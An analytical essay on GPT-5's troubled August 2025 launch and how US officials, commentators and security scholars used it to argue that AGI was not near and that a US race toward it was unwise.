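# GPT-5, AI Bubble Talk and the National Security Skeptics of Near-Term AGI

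## What GPT-5 was expected to show, and how its launch went

GPT-5 is an artificial intelligence model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released on August 7, 2025. It came more than two years after GPT-4, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised hopes for it. Many users were disappointed. Over the following weeks, some US officials, market analysts and security scholars saw the disappointment and talk of a bubble in AI investment as reasons to doubt that artificial general intelligence was near. The opposing view had real support in Washington. By the summer of 2025, several members of Congress and their advisers spoke of advanced AI as a race that the United States had to win against China, and one witness told them the decisive technology might be less than two years away.

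### AGI, scaling and reasoning models

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. OpenAI's mission statement, quoted by Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, defines it as a system able to generate up to $100 billion in profits, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman is afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation*. Superintelligence, or ASI, usually refers to a later stage, when AI is well beyond the best human minds. An AGI skeptic here is someone who doubts that AGI will arrive within a few years, but who may still think that today's AI matters a great deal to the economy or the armed forces.

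A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. For years developers improved these models mainly by scaling, which means training with more data, computing power and parameters (the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Goldman explains that each leap takes exponentially more investment. "Slowing returns" can therefore mean either that models gain less from each added dollar of computing power or that they improve more slowly from year to year. The first can happen without the second if spending grows fast enough.

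Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 offer another way to improve performance. They work through a problem at length before answering, so they use extra computing power on each question as well as in training. GPT-5 combined a reasoning model and a faster, more conventional one under a single name, and that decision caused much of the trouble at its launch.

### How far belief in AGI had spread in Washington

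The idea of an AGI race took hold under President Biden. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes three beliefs that became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release in late 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, keeping advanced chips away from China becomes urgent. But the first sweeping chip controls came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and AGI was only part of the motive for them.

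The boldest official call for a race to AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. On November 19, 2024, it sent lawmakers 32 recommendations. The first one in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which would make them a top national priority. It defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

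All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which is strong evidence that the idea had become respectable. It is weaker evidence that they shared a forecast, because the recommendation gave no date for AGI and they voted on the report as a whole. Congress did not have to act on the recommendation. Commissioners were still promoting the program the following February, when Axios (2025) interviewed two of them about it.

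The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI on June 25, 2025, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Representative Ritchie Torres said the United States should pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. Jill Tokuda asked whether a state that lost control of its AI could create an independent superintelligent actor. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research and development.

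Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the committee that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data center, could be possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, written that week, took the hearing as a sign of a lasting shift, but conceded that this "might just be wishful thinking". There was reason for caution, since only four of the fourteen members who spoke used the words AGI or superintelligence. Most questions were about chip smuggling, electricity, jobs, Chinese espionage and whether states should be free to regulate AI. Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist on the panel, opened by stressing how hard it was to predict where the technology would go. Even Mark Beall, the witness most worried about superintelligence, said nobody knew when AGI might arrive.

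Transformer reports that officials in the second Trump administration disagreed about whether AGI was imminent. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sought global dominance largely through diffusion, the wide adoption of American technology. So by August, belief in near-term AGI was common enough in Washington to be worth arguing against, but it had never been the government's settled view.

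### Why so much rode on one model

OpenAI's earlier releases had led people to expect a large improvement from GPT-5. Scaling drove the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, and *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) quotes William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, recalling each step as "a massive jump." It was natural to treat GPT-5 as a test of whether this would continue. Another jump of the same size would suggest that more computing power was carrying AI toward AGI, while a small step would suggest that progress was leveling off.

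The long wait for GPT-5 made the experiment look more important than it was. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts the delays that followed. In December 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the project was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. In February 2025, Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap, and in April he postponed GPT-5 again and released o3 and o4-mini instead.

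Those interim releases spoil the comparison. By August, paying customers had already seen a good part of the progress since GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the technical document that went with the launch, presents GPT-5's reasoning model as the successor to o3, which was less than four months old, and its fast model as the successor to GPT-4o. A customer who moved from o3 to GPT-5 was judging a few months of work. Only someone who remembered the original GPT-4 was judging two years of it. (What the benchmark scores say about either interval is a separate matter from how the launch felt.)

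Altman had promised "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be smarter than GPT-4, which he called the dumbest model that people would ever have to use again. In July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he spoke of the Manhattan Project and of scientists who look at their creation and ask, "What have we done?" Windows Central took this as a comment on GPT-5 and ran a headline about Altman's fear of the model. It conceded that he had not specified what worried him about it. In eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, the comparison concerns AI development in general, and Altman's story about GPT-5 is a separate one, in which he tests the model on a question that he could not answer himself. eWeek's reading looks safer because it claims less about GPT-5.

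The night before the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, which 9to5Mac's *How to watch OpenAI's 'longer than usual' GPT-5 reveal* took as a hint that GPT-5 was coming. He also told journalists at a briefing that using the model felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic", and called it a "significant step" toward AGI. He did not say that GPT-5 was AGI, and in the same week he said that AGI was "not a super useful term". OpenAI's formal claims were more modest than the expectations Altman had created, but most people judged the launch by those expectations.

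### The launch, step by step

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and OpenAI gave GPT-5 to all of them, including free users who had never had a reasoning model. In the new system, a fast model answered most questions, a reasoning model handled the harder ones, and a router chose between them. OpenAI says the router weighs the type and complexity of a conversation, the tools it needs, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions took over. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI told customers that they no longer needed to pick the right model for a task. It also removed GPT-4o and GPT-5's other predecessors from ChatGPT without notice.

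GPT-5's launch first went wrong during the livestream, when OpenAI showed bar charts that misled viewers about the model's results. Altman later blamed human error by exhausted staff, according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Talks GPT-5 Launch Mistakes and Future Plans* (2025).

The router then failed for "a chunk of the day", Altman wrote on Friday, August 8, in remarks that Axios' *AI+* (2025) quotes, and as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Some questions that should have gone to the reasoning model went to the fast one. Users posted examples of GPT-5 getting simple mathematics and geography wrong. The failure most affected free users, who stood to gain most from the upgrade because they were supposed to get a reasoning model for the first time. Some of them got quick, shallow answers instead. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies such routers, also suspected that the router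 sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and that joining their answers introduced contradictions, but he told Goldman that he could not confirm this.

Paying customers also complained about limits on the reasoning model, and many missed GPT-4o, often for reasons that had little to do with intelligence. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, describes users who found the new model cold, more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend. One wrote that they had lost their only friend overnight. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, by a technology columnist who was otherwise impressed with GPT-5, calls the reaction the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history.

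OpenAI retreated within days, restoring GPT-4o for paying subscribers, raising the limits on reasoning, repairing the router and promising to show users which model was answering them. On August 14, Altman and two other executives had dinner with reporters in San Francisco. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," Altman said, in a passage from The Verge that OODA Loop reproduces. He added that traffic from developers who build on OpenAI's models had doubled in 48 hours and that the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run its models. Roytburg reports that Altman also said OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them.

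Most of these launch problems have no bearing on how close AGI is. The broken router, the bad chart and the withdrawn personality were failures of product management that OpenAI could fix in a week. The chip shortage is more relevant, because it suggests that OpenAI chose its public model partly based on what it had enough chips to serve to hundreds of millions of people. If Altman was right about the unreleased models, GPT-5 was not the best evidence of what OpenAI could build. But he was defending the company after a bad week, and outsiders could not check his claim.

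One complaint remained after the repairs. Falcon told Goldman that the step from four to five "was not noticeably better", and that this was why people were upset. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the technology behind ChatGPT, went further and wrote that nobody with "intellectual integrity" could now believe that pure scaling would produce AGI. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, answered that the company's scaling laws, the regularities that link more training resources to better performance, still held. Axios gave a more mundane explanation, which fits the system's design. GPT-5's reasoning model was a larger advance than its fast model, and its greatest strength was coding, which most ChatGPT users never saw and which does not make for viral posts.

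Neither Marcus nor Lightcap could settle the matter in the first week. A disappointing flagship model is some evidence against the expectation that each new numbered release will bring as large an improvement as the previous one did. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning models, which were the newer source of progress and which many GPT-5 users barely used at first.

### What would make August 2025 a turning point

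A product launch can produce months of commentary without changing anything. August 2025 counts as a turning point in how Washington thought about AGI only if the evidence passes each of three tests.

Showing that GPT-5's launch changed beliefs or policy requires evidence that a person's views, an agency's position or a law changed after August. A skeptical speech in September proves little if the speaker was just as skeptical in June. Mahnken's testimony and the AI Action Plan show that caution about forecasts and enthusiasm for diffusion both predated GPT-5.

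The change must also have happened because of GPT-5 or the talk of a bubble. This is the hardest test to pass, because there were plenty of other possible causes in 2025. A new president took office in January, and on the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that prompted new calls for deregulation. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, was arguing against export controls, in which it had an obvious commercial interest. An official citing GPT-5 as a reason for a policy is some evidence of its influence, but people also cite recent examples to support what they already wanted to do.

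Finally, the change must have lasted. Much stronger models arrived in 2026, and anyone who doubted near-term AGI because GPT-5 was weak had reason to reconsider. If officials dropped their doubts then, the change in August 2025 was a temporary shift in mood. If a skeptical policy survived, it matters which argument supported it. The case for spreading American AI widely, for example, can hold whether AGI is two years away or twenty, so its survival would not by itself show that GPT-5 had changed anyone's mind.

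## What US officials and Washington insiders said after the launch

On August 9, 2025, two days after GPT-5 came out, David Sacks posted an essay of about 600 words on X. Sacks was a venture capitalist and a senior White House adviser to President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the essay, which begins, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe.

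Sacks never named GPT-5 in the essay, though journalists soon treated it as a sign that the model had changed minds in Washington. He wrote about "the latest releases of AI models" and praised OpenAI for some open models that it had just published. The timing makes it likely that he had GPT-5 in mind, but his argument was about competition between companies and would have worked just as well if users had loved the new model. The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the essay on Marginal Revolution even though he wrote that he was "quite pleased with GPT-5".

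### Sacks's case against a rapid takeoff

Sacks was arguing against the theory of a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model improves itself, its developer leaves every rival behind, and superintelligence soon follows. If that were happening, he reasoned, one company should be pulling ahead. Instead, he saw that the leading models had similar benchmark scores and that companies kept overtaking one another with each release. He also saw models specializing in areas such as coding, math or personality, with none becoming best at everything.

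The similar scores are evidence against forecasts that a small early lead would keep growing. Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues noted in *Is AI hitting a wall?* (2025), a Financial Times article, that OpenAI once seemed to have an insurmountable lead, but Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI had narrowed it by August 2025. The scores are much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because several companies can approach it at the same speed and reach it within months of one another.

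Sacks was also comparing publicly available models. OpenAI had an unreleased model that reached gold-medal standard in both the international mathematics and programming olympiads that summer. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that a company whose AI could automate AI research would have even more reason to keep it secret, since it could use the system to speed up its own work. The early stages of a takeoff might therefore not show up in public rankings.

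Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disputed the premise that everyone's models were about the same and had stopped improving in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). He had changed his main model several times that year, usually to one from a different company. His objection about stalled improvement does not fit the August essay, in which Sacks praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance". Mowshowitz also conceded that the competition was closer than one would have expected, and Sacks's argument mostly depends on that point.

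Sacks wrote that the overtaking "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". That is correct, and the overtaking shows that no company had achieved one by August 2025. But in the theory he was rejecting, takeoff does not begin until AI can do AI research by itself, so the close race of 2025 fits both that theory and his own view. *AI #129*, an August issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, makes the same point more bluntly: "the predicted consequences of things that haven't happened yet, haven't happened yet." Frequent overtaking also means that the best available model keeps improving, which is a poor reason to think that AGI is far away.

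Specialization is the weakest of Sacks's three observations. It suggests that customers will want several models. But he listed coding as a specialty, and a model that excelled at coding and research could speed up AI development even if it was weak in areas such as personality and poetry.

Further down, Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that people still had to choose the goal, supply the context, check the output and repeat the process. This point bears more directly on AGI, because an AI that matched people at most cognitive tasks should not need so much supervision. Sacks fairly described how most people used AI in mid-2025, but he did not say how fast the need for supervision was shrinking, which he would have had to do to turn his description into a forecast.

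That passage also contains his only dismissal of AGI by name. "Apocalyptic predictions of job loss", he wrote, were "as overhyped as AGI itself". The remark is an aside, and he attached no date or probability to it. Most of the essay is about market power. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, its main point was that no single model was likely to dominate. Sacks worried most about a dystopia in which corporate and state power combined to use AI for censorship, and he thought that five strong American competitors made this less likely. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, could not tell which five he meant and listed eight American companies doing frontier work.

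Sacks hedged more than his first line suggests. "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," he wrote, adding that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. With those caveats, the essay is a reasonable snapshot of the industry in August 2025. The evidence supports saying that a rapid takeoff had not happened yet, but not that the people who warned of one "were wrong".

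Sacks kept up the theme. In November, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) covered his claim that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning the public against AI. The claim is about his opponents' money and motives and has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. The researchers he had in mind were still worried. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with several of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In August, Russell had also told the Financial Times that the situation resembled the eve of the 1980s "AI winter", when investors fled a technology that was not making money, so he evidently saw no contradiction between fearing a bubble and fearing AGI.

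### Krishnan and the meaning of "imminent"

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further than Sacks. He wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a distraction, had done harm and was "now effectively proven wrong". He said he would write about this separately. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5 was the only reason he had given by September 9.

Krishnan did not say what he meant by "imminent". If he meant within six months or perhaps a year, Mowshowitz thought he had a point, because GPT-5 was a clue to what OpenAI had in the works. If he meant within several years, as people who plan for AGI tend to, one model released in August 2025 could make a forecast for 2027 look less likely but could not prove him right.

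Jack Clark of Anthropic stood by the forecast he had given Congress in June, writing on August 31 that things were still "pretty well on track" for the end of 2026. Mowshowitz thought this much too early. He also pointed to a March 2025 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz put the true figure in September at about 40%, and lower still for code that reached finished products. One of his readers replied that Amodei might have meant only code at Anthropic. Even so, Krishnan could have made a stronger case by citing this prediction, because a missed deadline is better evidence against Anthropic's forecasts than a rival company's disappointing product.

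The missing definition matters because skeptics differ widely. Gary Marcus, who had called GPT-5 a failure of scaling, was asked on X about a range of 4 to 15 years for AGI. He said he could probably agree on 8 to 15 years and that 4 seemed "awfully unlikely". Marcus and Krishnan could both say that AGI was not imminent, but a government that accepted Marcus's estimate would expect AGI in the 2030s and have good reason to start preparing.

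Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that whether someone's median forecast is 6 years or 15 should make little difference to what they do now. He thinks the chance of extreme change within about three years should matter more. A 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research in that time, rather than 20%, could justify a different strategy. Krishnan's statement would be useful to policymakers if it included his estimate of that chance.

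In September, he gave a different account of the AI race. He told a Politico conference on September 16 that AI was in an "early era", like the internet in the 1990s, and that heavy regulation could stifle it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports. The next day he said that the race covered chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share". He suggested measuring this by counting tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) notes that tokens would be hard to count, especially for Chinese systems.

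Market share is a sensible goal for a government that does not expect any country to win a decisive victory soon. It would be a poor goal if the government expected AGI in two years, since having the best model might then matter far more than having the most customers. Krishnan's two positions therefore fit together well. This does not show that GPT-5 led him from one to the other, since spreading American technology was already central to the AI Action Plan in July. He had not given up on scaling either, and in the same Politico appearance he wanted enough data centers and energy to train increasingly large models.

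### Reports of a changed mood

Several writers said that doubts about AGI were spreading through Washington. The most quoted source was Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, who posted that the question of what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure" had already "percolated in the DC world". He wrote that in one week "tons of people who barely use AI" had asked him, their friend in AI policy, that question. Kasten himself did not consider GPT-5 a failure.

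Kasten had a theory about why his friends did. Public and private employers often allow only certain chatbots. In his example, a worker who cannot use one company's model at the office goes home and uses whichever other model they happened to try first, so they never learn much about the one they are missing. People like that would have to judge GPT-5 largely from what they read about it. The story is plausible, and Kasten called it a "stylized anecdote". His post is decent evidence that people were asking the question, but he did not say how many of them worked in government or what they had thought in July.

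In the boldest report, Heikkilä and colleagues at the Financial Times cited analysts as saying that "with AGI no longer considered a risk", Washington had turned to making sure that American chips and models "rule the world". They did not name the analysts or say who had stopped considering AGI a risk. The one policy specialist they quoted on the point, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said that the administration's eagerness to help other countries adopt American AI was "likely due to a different belief" about the chances of a sudden takeoff. McBride was inferring the administration's belief from its policy, and he seems to have been comparing Trump's team with Biden's. If so, the change he described began with an election rather than with GPT-5.

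The article also calls for caution because it originally quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, misleadingly. It quoted him as saying that it made sense for people to focus on applications more than on "abstract ideas like AGI", but left out his next sentence, in which he warned that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly". This made Brundage, a critic of the slowdown story, appear to support it. Obsolete reports that the newspaper restored the sentence after he complained, without telling readers about the change.

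Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicts that policymakers would "no doubt" pick up the idea of a slowdown and that preparing for transformative AI would "seem less urgent", though it is often read as a description of the mood. The argument starts from Altman's statement to Congress in May 2023 that releasing better models step by step gives people and institutions time to adjust. Transformer agrees that this had mostly worked, because each impressive release from GPT-4 to o3 showed policymakers that AI was advancing. A release that looked like a failure could convince them of the opposite, regardless of progress in the labs. In June, the same newsletter had hoped for a lasting shift, but if one bad launch could undo that shift by August, it was never very durable.

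These accounts share much of their evidence, so they are only partly independent. Obsolete describes the slowdown story as "ossifying in elite circles", based mainly on Kasten's post, Sacks's essay and McBride's remark to the Financial Times. The Financial Times and Transformer also rely on Sacks's essay. Together, the accounts show that by mid-August some people in Washington were using GPT-5 to argue that AGI was far off. Nobody had asked the same officials for their views before and after the launch, so nobody knew how many had changed their minds.

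Officials' private beliefs are even harder to know. People who want to sell more American chips abroad have a reason to call AGI distant whatever they believe, and those who want tighter export controls have a reason to exaggerate how badly Washington has been misled.

The same problem affects reports about the AI industry. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes executives dropping the term "AGI", which they had used constantly a few months before. In January, Altman had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said in April that AGI would arrive "within three to five years", but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Goldman thinks GPT-5's reception was among the biggest causes of the change.

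Schmidt comes closest to a documented change of heart, though he told people to stop obsessing over the technology rather than withdrawing a forecast about it. Altman had other reasons to avoid the term AGI. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would restrict Microsoft's access to future technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI, and the two companies were arguing over that clause. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that Altman was trying to escape regulation. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Tegmark could not prove the motive, but he was right that a company can stop talking about AGI while still trying to build it. Executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled".

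### The "reverse DeepSeek moment"

Mowshowitz gave the fullest explanation of how a model launch could mislead Washington. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he compares the reaction to GPT-5 with the panic over DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. R1 was a good model, he writes, but well behind the best American ones. It seemed better because it arrived at the right moment, came in an attractive app that displayed its reasoning, and was believed to have cost only $6 million. Many people concluded that China had caught up.

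GPT-5, he argues, had the same kind of luck in reverse. People assumed that OpenAI had spent vastly more computing power on it than on earlier models, when it had in fact designed GPT-5 to be efficient. The faulty launch, the interim releases and the name itself did the rest. (Whether the model was in fact on trend is a question for the measurements.)

The comparison with R1 shows that the same audience can err in both directions, but it doesn't hold for the stock market. Investors sold technology shares heavily after R1 but barely reacted to GPT-5. Mowshowitz takes this as a hint that investors understood GPT-5 better than Washington did. It could equally mean that they cared about OpenAI's customers and revenue, which were growing, and had never put much weight on AGI.

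He then makes two claims about Washington that are in tension. The first is that people there were "somehow rapidly deciding" that GPT-5 had failed and that AGI was no longer a worry, which could lead to terrible decisions. He blames this partly on officials who saw the race as a contest for market share and found the story convenient. The second is that those officials had made up their minds long before. He writes that Sacks had been saying the same thing since joining the administration, that its main decisions on chips came from priorities it already had, and that GPT-5 therefore "changes nothing".

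Both claims can be true if they are about different people. The launch may have given Sacks and Krishnan a new example for a position they already held, and also persuaded congressional staff, agency officials or executives who had no firm view. Mowshowitz has good evidence for the first effect. His evidence for the second is Kasten's post and the Financial Times article. He also has a stake in the question, because he believes that AGI is probably coming and that export controls on China are vital.

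Dean Ball, who had worked on the AI Action Plan at the White House and left in August, disagreed with Krishnan. He wrote that AI had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and said people who alleged a slowdown because of GPT-5 were "fooling themselves". Ball had left the administration on good terms. He thanked both Sacks and Krishnan, and Krishnan said he would miss talking to him in the hallways.

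Daniel Eth, another commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, predicted that as soon as a rival released something better than GPT-5, people would stop saying that AI had hit a wall and start saying that OpenAI had lost its lead.

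## How security scholars used GPT-5 to argue against an AGI race

Sacks and Krishnan made their case in posts on X, while scholars of war and technology published longer arguments between August and November 2025. Many of these scholars cared less about when AGI would arrive than about whether the United States should race toward it. A person can oppose the race while expecting AGI soon, so some of their arguments don't depend on GPT-5.

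### Horowitz and Kahn on the missing finish line

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published the fullest version of the argument in Foreign Affairs in September. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) was a response to technologists who had told officials that whoever built AGI first would gain an enormous advantage. Days before Trump's second inauguration, they write, Altman told him that AGI would arrive within his term. Such warnings assume the rapid takeoff that Sacks had argued against.

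Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI is very powerful and still improving. But they argue that because researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, nobody knows what would count as reaching it, and any policy built around reaching it is "inherently dubious". This is a fair objection to a new Manhattan Project, since the original had a clear goal of building a bomb that worked. But disagreement over the definition is a poor reason to expect AI's effects to be small. Historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, yet countries that industrialized late fell behind. A government can also prepare for particular abilities, such as AI that does AI research unaided, without deciding which of them counts as AGI.

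The scholars use GPT-5 as evidence about the pace of progress. They write that the best language models still had many of the same problems as in 2022, including shallow reasoning, hallucinations, no long-term memory and "brittle generalization", which means failing on problems unlike those seen in training. They add that GPT-5 itself had "looked more like a normal advancement than a transformative breakthrough". As a result, they say, some of AGI's biggest promoters had become less enthusiastic, citing Altman and Eric Schmidt.

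The list of weaknesses does not show how severe each one still was. A model could hallucinate a tenth as often as its predecessor and still be listed as hallucinating. Anyone who expects AGI through steady progress would have predicted "a normal advancement" for August 2025, and a run of such advances can lead to AGI, at a date that depends on their size and frequency. GPT-5 does count against the idea that a single release would leave all rivals behind, which is the idea Horowitz and Kahn most want to defeat. The fact that Altman and Schmidt have cooled on AGI adds little. If GPT-5 caused the change, citing it counts the same evidence twice, and Altman also had a contract dispute with Microsoft that may have influenced him.

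### The diffusion argument

Horowitz and Kahn base most of their case on diffusion, arguing that even a transformative AI would change the world only as fast as people adopted it. Benjamin Franklin proved that lightning was electricity in 1752, Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799, and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s. Most homes still didn't get power outlets until years later, and no one ever captured the world market for electricity. The modern combustion engine was invented in Germany in 1876, but the American company Ford came to dominate the early car market because it was better at production. Likewise, one country could build the best AI while another got more use out of it.

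The scholars cite figures to show that AI is hard to adopt. By some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results, and according to industry surveys, 88 percent of pilots never reach production. The scholars blame integration problems and a poor match between the AI and the task. They want Washington to train public employees of all kinds to use AI, modernize its computers and data, and spend billions of dollars on procurement, especially for the Pentagon. Companies would then see AI working inside a large bureaucracy and find it less risky to try.

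Their comparison with electricity has a weakness, because an AI that matched people at most cognitive tasks could do much of the work of its own adoption, such as connecting old databases or rewriting procedures, whereas a dynamo could not wire a factory. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to two other advocates of the diffusion view, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The project also published the *AI 2027* scenario of a rapid takeoff. The failed pilots show that organizations struggled with the AI of 2025, but not whether a more reliable model would have rescued the projects. If it would have, frontier research is itself a way to speed up adoption.

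Diffusion also matters more for economic power than for some kinds of military power. National productivity depends on what millions of firms do, while a military cyber unit could start using a new model within weeks, even if most firms were slow to adopt it. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world economy, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would gain a sudden military edge.

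The political scientist James Fearon addresses the military question in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Horowitz co-edited and that RAND, a research organization, published the same month. Fearon argues that AGI would be unlikely to give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or a perfect defense against them. No one could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, vary its routines or keep systems off networks. Even a state with a huge lead in AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon still sees dangers in AGI, since it might help small groups build biological or chemical weapons. But if he is right, the case for a desperate race is weak even if AGI is only two years away, so his argument does not depend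 on GPT-5 having disappointed.

Many opponents of the race also believed that China was not racing to AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a shared AGI race "a powerful, yet misleading narrative". Horowitz and Kahn cite Beijing's AI Plus Initiative, which aims for widespread AI adoption across industries by 2027, but they grant that China also invests in AGI. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, favors a long-term approach, but in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025) he notes that DeepSeek is an exception and that China may be pursuing AGI covertly, which GPT-5's reception in America could neither confirm nor rule out.

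### Lindsay's near-zero odds

Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, is a far more thorough AGI skeptic. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), published on November 24, puts the chances of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". Lindsay stops short of exactly zero only because quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that the planet will turn into a giant baby.

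Lindsay's confidence comes partly from defining AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. This is a stricter standard than matching people at most tasks. An AI could take over most office work and much of military planning and still not meet it.

Lindsay's main reason is philosophical. He borrows John Haugeland's 1979 line that "computers don't give a damn" and argues that this is still true of language models, which he says cannot make real moral or institutional commitments. He applies this argument to war through the OODA loop, a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors have automated much of the observing, precise weapons have automated much of the acting, and AI can now fill in missing data. But judgment guides the whole cycle and draws on goals, values and norms. Lindsay thinks judgment remains "as much a human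 function as it was in the Bronze Age", and he expects armed forces to depend more on people as they automate more.

Lindsay is persuasive that someone must decide what a war is for, but it is less clear that this keeps AGI out of reach. A system that cares about nothing can still pursue a goal that somebody gives it, and it might plan a campaign better than a general who does care. Commanders might also hand over decisions they ought to keep, and Lindsay himself warns of officers who depend too much on AI. Another drawback is that he relies on an argument from 1979 that almost no new model could count against. Lindsay never mentions GPT-5, and nothing suggests that a better launch would have changed his estimate.

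Lindsay also argues that the people warning about AGI have reasons to exaggerate. AI companies need investors, and safety rules would burden their smaller competitors. Defense contractors and procurement offices can sell more by raising the prospect of a Chinese victory. Lindsay sees this as securitization, a familiar pattern in which people present a problem as a grave threat to national security. He says the same thing happened in cybersecurity, where people talked up catastrophic cyberwar and neglected everyday espionage. These incentives are a good reason to check industry forecasts carefully, but they cannot show that the forecasts are wrong, and the argument does not apply well to worried academics with nothing to sell.

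Lindsay's most original claim is that a financial crisis caused by investors fleeing AI "could be more problematic for global security than any intelligence explosion". He thinks the industry is probably in the mania phase of a bubble, and a crash might come while China was completing its military preparations for Taiwan and the war in Ukraine still carried a nuclear risk. His ranking of the two dangers depends on how likely he thinks AGI is. If AGI is practically impossible, a crash is the greater worry, but someone who gave AGI a 10 percent chance by 2030 could accept everything he writes about a crash and still consider an intelligence explosion the greater danger.

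### Schmidt's article and a crumbling consensus

One of the writers Lindsay mocks is Eric Schmidt, who had written with Henry Kissinger and others that the coming of AGI would create an existential security dilemma. By then Schmidt had changed his tone. On August 19, twelve days after GPT-5's release, he and Selina Xu published an article in The New York Times urging Silicon Valley to stop obsessing over superhuman AI. The article might have drawn little notice in Washington if an ordinary technology executive had written it, but Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and through it had done a lot to teach Washington to see AI as a contest with China.

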